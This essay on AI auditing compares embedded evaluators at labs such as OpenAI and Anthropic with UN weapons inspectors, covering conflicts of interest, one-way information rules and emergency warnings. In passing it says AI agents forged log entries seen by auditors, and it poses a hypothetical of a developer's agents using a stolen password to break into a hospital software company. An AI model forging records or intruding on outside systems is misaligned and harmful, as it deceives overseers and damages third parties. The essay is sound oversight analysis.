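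Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so so far, and in November it named METR as one of four organisations for embedded assessments.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make audits harder. An engineer who hears that a colleague was dismissed for how he talked to METR, and cannot find out what he did wrong, may send an auditor's next question to the legal department. The three researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid. A developer could reduce the problem by listing in writing what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to punish honest mistakes. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Auditors could also ask to interview some employees without telling managers which ones.

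### Payment and other business

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators spent the credits on the investigation, so the credits were not income. But the investigators could not have finished without them, and OpenAI controlled how fast they could be used.

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) each, they would total 6.5 billion tokens. At the first visit's limit of 40 million tokens a minute, one pass through them would take about 2.7 hours, so the twelve searches that the investigators eventually ran would take about 33 hours. At the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, the twelve searches would take a little over three hours. A limit on speed therefore restricts what a team with two days on site can ask.

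Embedded evaluators are expensive, and developers have started to pay for them directly. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

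The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work itself because the work is urgent, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also do other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier.

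On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times lists three minimum conditions, which Accenture meets only in part:

- **No ownership or control by a frontier AI company.** Nothing suggests that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture.
- **No other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.** Accenture fails this condition unless a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff count as insignificant.
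- **No payment that depends on the findings.** Neither company has announced such a payment. But Accenture could lose later work if Anthropic disliked its findings, even if the fee for each audit were fixed.

The case for Accenture is that it has many other clients, so it could lose Anthropic with less harm than a small firm could. It can also hire quickly in a field that has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. But a damaging report about Claude could hurt the business Accenture is building around Claude. Accenture's evaluators work in a separate unit, which helps only if their pay and promotion do not depend on the sales staff's results.

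Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It placed a team at Anthropic after talks about an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. Anthropic therefore has at least one evaluator that it does not pay, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the Accenture deal is not exclusive. If METR and Accenture separately examined the same question and each published its answer, readers could compare the two.

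The value of the six developers' voluntary pledge in the White House accord of 29 September depends on what each company means by "independent". Accenture would count as independent if the word referred only to ownership, but not under the researchers' letter. A company could also keep such a pledge and still replace an auditor whose questions it disliked.

### Tips about rivals

Evaluators who work at several developers are likely to hear claims at one developer about another, partly because engineers change employers and keep in touch with former colleagues. A developer may sincerely worry that a rival is cutting corners, but it would also benefit if auditors spent months investigating that rival. Suppose a manager at one lab tells an embedded evaluator that a competitor has trained a dangerous model and hidden it from its auditors. Auditors could handle this like a tip from an intelligence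 agency, by having a tip holder log it and seeking evidence from sources other than the first lab.

Auditors could adopt Blix's one-way rule when one lab gives them a tip about another, because the lab that supplies the tip is not its subject. That lab would learn the findings only from the published report, like everyone else. The rule matters more as the same evaluators work with more developers. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. An evaluator who has seen how one lab trains its models could help another just by asking a well-informed question. Separate teams for each developer would reduce this risk, but a small non-profit may not have enough specialists to form them.

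### Testing the safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that defined the four assurance levels, also includes rules on conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would require a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and its auditor in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the problems first-hand and would have to follow the rules themselves.

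Disclosure would add little in Accenture's case, because its partnership with Anthropic was public from the start. A waiting period would stop an evaluator from taking a job at Anthropic straight after the audit, but it would not affect a continuing contract between the two firms. The letter's ban on other significant business with the developer would be more effective, but it would also exclude many large firms that could supply staff, including most that already help businesses use AI.

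| Point of influence | Proposed safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge | A developer that invites auditors can refuse |
| Selection of records | A statement of what each record covers, and random checks like METR's | The developer may have altered every copy |
| Staff | Interviews as part of the agreed access | Employees may fear for their jobs |
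| Review of the draft | Developers may correct facts but not influence conclusions | Changes of emphasis fall between the two |
| Payment | Disclosure now, and money from someone other than the developer later | Auditors still depend on the developer for access and computing credits |
| Other business | Disclosure, or the letter's ban | Someone has to decide what is "significant" |
| Tips about rivals | A one-way rule | Evaluators' questions can still give things away |

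The assurance levels instead indicate how much readers should trust an audit. METR's investigators gathered more direct evidence than a typical level 1 audit requires, but they had six days on site instead of months, and they studied only one incident. They also assumed that OpenAI was not actively deceiving them, so the investigation could not have ranked above level 2. With such a label, readers would have known at once that the investigators had assumed OpenAI's honesty rather than established it.

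Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed protocol gives a harsher result. METR would get at most 2 for *P*, which grades who controls the auditor, because it is a separate organisation but had no enforceable right of access. It would get 0 for *S*, the separation between the technical components of auditor and subject, wherever its conclusions depend on Sol's analysis of its own conduct. OpenAI controlled the logs, which normally earns 1 for *E*, the integrity of the evidence, and agents had forged some of the entries. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so it would be 0, the same as for a company that reviews itself.

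That grade identifies a real weakness but summarizes the investigation poorly. It would have been 0 after both the second and third visits, although the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity after the second and over 90% after the third. The protocol instead puts coverage in a separate statement that must accompany each important record. METR's account of its transcripts roughly serves as such a statement and is more useful to readers than the grade.

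California's two new laws, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on the registry of evaluators, mostly concern auditors. The registry could help with conflicts of interest if it showed which evaluators also sell services to developers. But neither law requires a developer to submit to outside evaluation, so a developer that invites auditors can still decide whom to admit, what they may ask and which records they see first.

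Auditors could get some protection without a law by insisting on a few terms before they start work. One of the most valuable is the right to tell readers about the scope and gaps of their work, which METR secured. Auditors could also insist on keeping a copy of each draft and the changes the developer requested. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could read the drafts in confidence and judge whether a developer had corrected an error or softened a conclusion.

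## What a firewall costs

A firewall protects an audit by blocking information, some of which would have been useful. If inspectors may not report back to the agency that sent a tip, the agency cannot learn that its informant was wrong, and the inspectors cannot ask it about a machine they don't recognise. Critics of Blix's one-way rule expected losses like these to weaken the inspections in Iraq.

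### The argument for two-way exchange

The Institute for Science and International Security made this criticism most fully in 2002. It argued that it was shortsighted to cut off all information from inspectors to governments in order to protect the inspectors from accusations of spying. It described a cycle in which a government tells inspectors about a site, the inspectors visit and report what they found, and the government revises its assessment and sends them better information. The Institute thought this exchange could produce the most valuable information inspectors would get.

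The government benefits too. It can discount new stories from an informant whose earlier ones kept proving false. It can also see whether inspectors are using its information effectively and appropriately, which gives it the confidence to send more.

The Institute considered Iraq's purchasing abroad especially suitable for exchanging information. Suppose a government reports that a machine tool has reached Iraq. If inspectors find it and describe its condition, the government learns more about Iraq's suppliers and its own sources, and may also be able to prosecute the exporter. Governments also helped inspectors. In earlier inspections, when inspectors found *dual-use* equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the supplying country for more information.

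The Institute approved of Blix's efforts to keep inspectors impartial, wanted a controlled procedure for sharing only relevant information, and opposed using inspections for intelligence missions outside their mandate. But it warned that ending two-way exchange altogether would make inspections less credible as well as less effective. That is plausible, since inspectors who miss hidden weapons also lose credibility.

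### Why access depends on trust

The main reply is that a good tip is useless if inspectors cannot reach the site while the evidence is still there. A state might keep a lawful air-defence post beside a workshop that inspectors want to see. If it expects its enemies to read the inspectors' notes, it has a reason to delay the inspectors even if the workshop is doing nothing illicit. The Institute's procedure would keep information about the post out of the exchange, but the accused state would have to believe this, and Iraq had little reason to believe it given UNSCOM's history.

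Blix told reporters that his staff took no instructions from any government, and called this independence the "added value" of international inspections, according to UN News' *Blix makes case for return of UN weapons inspectors to Iraq*.

In January 2003, Hans Blix reported that Iraq had given UN inspectors prompt access in all but one case (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). The threat of invasion could explain this even if Iraq did not trust the inspectors.

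### Working out the trade-off

In this invented example, agencies share more true tips when they get findings back, but the accused states then obstruct inspectors more often. "Usable access" means inspectors get in early enough and can look around freely enough to find the violation.

| | Two-way exchange | One-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| True tips shared | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of usable access | 50% | 90% |
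| Violations found, on average | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The one-way rule finds slightly more violations, although agencies withhold two of the five tips. To get the general condition, let *T* be the number of true tips and *A* the chance of usable access, with 1 for the one-way rule and 2 for two-way exchange. The one-way rule finds more when

*T*₁ × *A*₁ > *T*₂ × *A*₂

Dividing both sides by *T*₂ × *A*₁ gives

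*T*₁ / *T*₂ > *A*₂ / *A*₁

Inspectors find more violations under the one-way rule only if the ratio of tips shared (one-way to two-way) exceeds the ratio of access rates (two-way to one-way). Here the first ratio is 3/5, or 0.60, and the second is 50/90, or about 0.56, so the margin is small. If the one-way rule raised access only to 80%, inspectors would find 2.4 violations and would do better with two-way exchange.

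If access is the same under both rules, the second ratio is 1, and any loss of tips makes the one-way rule worse at finding violations. Iraq in early 2003 may have been close to this case. A state that can leave a treaty, or a developer that invites auditors voluntarily, can more easily refuse access, so trust should matter more.

If the inspectors in the example also have two good leads from their own work, the better access they get under the one-way rule helps with those too. The totals become 7 × 50% = 3.5 under two-way exchange and 5 × 90% = 4.5 under the one-way rule, so an inspectorate that can find its own leads loses less by adopting a firewall. But if inspectors have only the tips, and without suppliers' help fail to recognise one in ten of the violations they see, the one-way total falls from 2.7 to 2.43, which is lower than the total under two-way exchange.

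The calculation assumes that the withheld tips are no better than the others. Agencies might withhold tips from their most sensitive sources, and those tips could concern the best-hidden sites. The calculation also leaves out the harm that can result when information flows back to governments, such as helping one choose bombing targets. A state might reasonably prefer the one-way rule even if it meant finding fewer violations.

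### Whether agencies would share less

Losing tips would be a serious drawback of a firewall. In March 2003, Blix said he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many expert inspectors, according to Squassoni. Squassoni also reports critics' fear that agencies would have less incentive to share information if they got nothing in return.

Although the slow start to American sharing seemed to prove them right, the one-way rule was probably not the main reason for it. By 11 February 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, was telling senators that inspectors had received information on every site of high or moderate value, and the rule had not changed in the meantime.

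The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson offer a different explanation of why governments withhold intelligence. In their account, a government with secret evidence of cheating wants the cheater caught but fears exposing how it knows. The cheater might then change its phones, move its equipment or kill the informant. *Secrets in Global Governance* calls the losses from such changes *adaptation costs*. For example, the United States helped create and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, but refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities.

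An international body can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the evidence to a few vetted staff and publishing only its conclusions. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) tested this idea with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

On this view, a supplier mainly wants inspectors to catch the cheater and keep its source secret, and a one-way rule prevents neither. The rule might even encourage sharing, because a finding sent back to one agency could expose another agency's informant. But the study is about protecting the information inspectors receive, so it supports Blix's single intake channel more directly than his refusal to give anything back. Carnegie and Carson also warn that secrecy gives informed states subtle influence,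 since they can choose what to disclose.

### Help that only outsiders can give

Suppose inspectors find 600 undeclared AI chips in a warehouse. The manufacturer may know from the serial numbers who bought them, and customs officials in the exporting country may know where they were supposed to go. A strict one-way rule that covered every government would forbid inspectors from asking customs, because they would have to share the serial numbers, which are part of what they found.

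Inspectors can reduce their need for outside help by building their own expertise. The panel that advised the UN Security Council on Iraq in March 1999 wanted more scientific analysis done in-house, to make results faster and more independent. It also saw advantages in the UN and the IAEA drawing their own conclusions from aerial and satellite images. Such expertise would help inspectors recognise an unfamiliar machine, but no laboratory can use a chip's serial number to work out who bought it, so inspectors would still have to ask someone for that information.

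Protecting witnesses can also require outside help. Squassoni notes that the UN had no ability to debrief or resettle defectors. UNSCOM's Charles Duelfer thought the commission could quickly have accounted for Iraq's weapons programmes if it had had 100 American residence permits to hand out. But an inspector who wants a visa for an engineer must tell a government who the engineer is. Inspectors would have to do the same if an engineer at a secret AI project asked them for protection.

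A firewall also duplicates work. If inspectors cannot tell an agency that a building is empty, its analysts may spend months watching it. When both teams study the same images, both have to pay for the analysis. But a second analysis can catch mistakes in the first. Inspectors did this when they exposed the forged Niger papers. A second analysis is most valuable when the evidence is disputed, and adds little when the question is only whether a building exists.

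### Too few people with clearance

An inspectorate needs people who can legally read the tips it receives, even if it sends nothing back. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, considers how the US government could share threat intelligence with AI labs. The government could give some lab staff security clearances, but they would need access to secure facilities, which newer labs may not have, and could tell few of their colleagues what they learned.

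Small audit teams would have the same difficulty. If only one person in a team of six has a clearance, nobody else can check how that person has interpreted a classified tip, and if that person leaves, the team cannot use the next tip. Recruiting from government might help, but in the case of Iraq, critics feared that UN contracts would deter the best experts, who would have to give up seniority and benefits for a short job.

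Mitch and colleagues suggest *tearlines*, declassified summaries that convey the main warning signs without revealing the source. Carnegie and Carson explain that such summaries often disappoint because they leave out the details needed to confirm a claim, and people distrust an unsupported claim from a government with an interest in the result. These defects are serious if inspectors use the summary as evidence, but matter less if inspectors use it only to choose which building to visit, because they will gather their own evidence there.

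Most of the team can then work without secrets. Nikita Smidovich, who ran UNMOVIC's training, said inspectors just had to spot "deviations from the norm" and did not need to be experts in chemical or biological weapons.

### Contact behind the barrier

People can ignore a firewall without anyone outside noticing. UNMOVIC's staff had to be UN employees, but Squassoni reports that some Americans were apparently able to take leave from their government jobs and keep their benefits. This does not mean that they passed on information, but if they had done so in conversation with an old colleague, there would have been no record of it.

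Well-controlled two-way exchange has the advantage that an overseer can check it. When officials exchange information in writing, the overseer can read the log and ask why a question about missiles led to an answer about air defences. If a ban pushes the same exchange into private conversations, the overseer sees none of it, and the accused state may trust a barrier that does not work.

An imperfect barrier can still be useful. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Carnegie and Carson argue that the protections were still worth having because they kept everyone else out. An inspectorate could strengthen its barrier by logging visits to the people who hold tips and asking staff to report contact with former employers. It should also avoid promising that nothing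 will get back to governments.

### Designs between the two rules

Before Blix took over, the 1999 UN panel recommended a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence providers. Even that panel accepted that inspectors might need to talk to the providers to clarify a tip or refine an assessment. Inspectorates therefore have several options between full exchange and complete silence.

| Design | What it allows | Who decides | How someone could abuse it |
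|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions without site data | Inspectors ask what an object is, or who bought it, without saying where they found it | The head of the inspectorate approves the wording | An agency works out the site from the question, or a seller lies to protect a customer |
| Delayed release | The supplier gets the finding after a fixed wait | The treaty or contract sets the wait in advance | An agency uses facts that stay true, such as the location of a bunker |
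| Separate intake team | A few staff discuss tips with suppliers but do not see inspection results | The head of the intake team, whom an outside reviewer checks | The team buries tips about a friendly state |
| Emergency exception | Inspectors send an immediate warning | Two named officials | Someone calls a routine finding an emergency |
| Equal release to all parties | Every party gets the same finding at the same time | The parties agree on the contents in advance | The party with the best satellites learns most from it |

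Technical questions work well for the 600 chips. The inspectors could ask the manufacturer about 1,000 serial numbers, including 400 from declared sites, so that the manufacturer could not tell which ones had aroused suspicion. Adding other items in this way works less well for a rare object. If only one laboratory in a country could own a certain machine, asking about the machine reveals the site.

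Delaying a report protects information that goes out of date. Guards change their routines and operators replace chips, so a six-month-old report on either may be of little use to an attacker. Buildings usually change more slowly, so inspectors would have to remove lasting details such as floor plans from the delayed report. They could still tell the agency whether its tip was true, which would let the agency judge its source, one of the main benefits the Institute wanted.

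A separate intake team limits who sees the tips but gives suppliers nothing in return. It works best alongside delayed release, with the intake team passing the result to suppliers after the wait.

Giving all member states the same information would be fairer than MIRI's proposed agreement, which guarantees full information only to the United States and China. But it would also spread sensitive details more widely and reveal to the accused state what inspectors had found. Equal release is reasonable for short, finished findings but not for raw data.

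A compromise such as delayed release could work better than either extreme. If agencies in the earlier example shared four tips under delayed release and inspectors had usable access in 80% of cases, the inspectors would find 3.2 violations, compared with 2.5 under two-way exchange and 2.7 under the one-way rule. These numbers are also invented, but a delay would be worthwhile if it recovered most of the tips and lost little trust.

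### The emergency exception

None of the other designs is meant for a danger that needs an immediate response. Weapons inspectors had one route for urgent news. The UN panel noted that their chairman could bring it to the Security Council. That might be fast enough for a hidden missile, but an AI system can break into a computer before the Council can meet.

An exception for AI auditors could work like this:

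1. An auditor sees signs of serious harm that is likely to happen before the ordinary report comes out.
2. The auditor and a duty officer agree on who could prevent or limit the harm. If the duty officer does not answer within 30 minutes, the auditor may act alone.
3. They tell those people only what they need to protect themselves, and make clear which parts nobody has confirmed.
4. They record the message and their reasons.
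5. Someone outside the audit team reviews the decision within a week, and the auditor's organisation publishes the number of warnings each year.

A warning needs less evidence than a finding. Suppose a false alarm would cost a company $10,000 in staff time, while a true one would prevent $1 million in damage. Ignoring other costs, the auditor should warn the company if the chance of a real attack is above about 1% (10,000/1,000,000). An auditor who waited to be 90% sure would send few false alarms but would let many attacks continue.

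The real threshold should be higher than 1%, because frequent false alarms teach people to ignore them. Mitch and colleagues similarly point out that too much information can crowd out the items that would help a security team stop an attack. The review in step 5 should also catch anyone who uses the exception to pass ordinary findings to an agency. A reviewer could ask what the agency did with each message. If it took no protective action after five "urgent" warnings in a row, the warnings were probably serving another purpose.

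### When an auditor finds a model attacking outside systems

Suppose an intelligence agency tells an auditor that it has seen odd traffic coming from a developer's network. The auditor then finds logs of an ongoing attack, in which the developer's AI agents are using a stolen password to enter the servers of a hospital software company.

Under any of these rules, the auditor should be able to tell the developer immediately, because the developer is the audited party and can shut the agents down. The rules differ on whom else the auditor can tell.

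| Rule | What the auditor can tell others | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict one-way rule | The published finding | Everyone, including the agency and the hospital software company | When the report comes out, probably weeks later |
| Technical questions without site data | A sample of the attack code, without names | An outside specialist or the agency | The same day |
| Delayed release | Whether the tip was true, and the finding without lasting details | The agency | After the wait, such as six months |
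| Separate intake team | A request for more detail about the tip, without the reason | The agency, through the intake team | The same day |
| Emergency exception | The stolen password, the affected servers and the addresses the agents are using | The hospital software company and one government cyber agency | Within an hour |
| Equal release to all parties | The confirmed finding | Every party at once | Perhaps several days |

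Only the emergency exception reliably gets a warning to the victim in time. The independent report on the Hugging Face attack came out more than five weeks after the period it covered, so an auditor who could speak only through a published report might warn the victim far too late. Technical questions could help the auditor understand the attack, but the hospital software company would still not know that it had to change its passwords. Equal release could make things worse if it described an unrepaired flaw to dozens of governments.

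The developer might promise to call the victim itself. The auditor should let it do so if it acts straight away, since the developer's engineers know the most about the agents. But the developer may prefer to finish an internal investigation first, or its lawyers may want to approve the wording. The auditor could set a one-hour deadline and call the victim directly if the developer misses it.

The auditor also needs to know which government office to call. Mitch and colleagues heard in interviews for the RAND report that the number of agency contact points creates confusion. They recommend a single federal agency as the main contact for AI labs, and think CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence-driven work better than CAISI. CISA seems the better choice for a warning about an attack, because the NSA might also want to exploit the same flaw.

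If the NSA had supplied the original tip, calling the agency would also confirm that the tip was right. Calling CISA instead would give the NSA less information, although CISA might need the NSA's help to stop the attack. The auditor could ask anyone who receives the warning to use it only to protect the affected systems, and the outside reviewer could check whether they did.

These arrangements have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress clarify that legal protections for sharing cyber threat information cover AI labs, and auditors would need similar protection. They would also need the developer's agreement, because calling the hospital software company might breach an ordinary confidentiality contract. The contract should therefore allow the call, name who can approve it and set the one-hour deadline.
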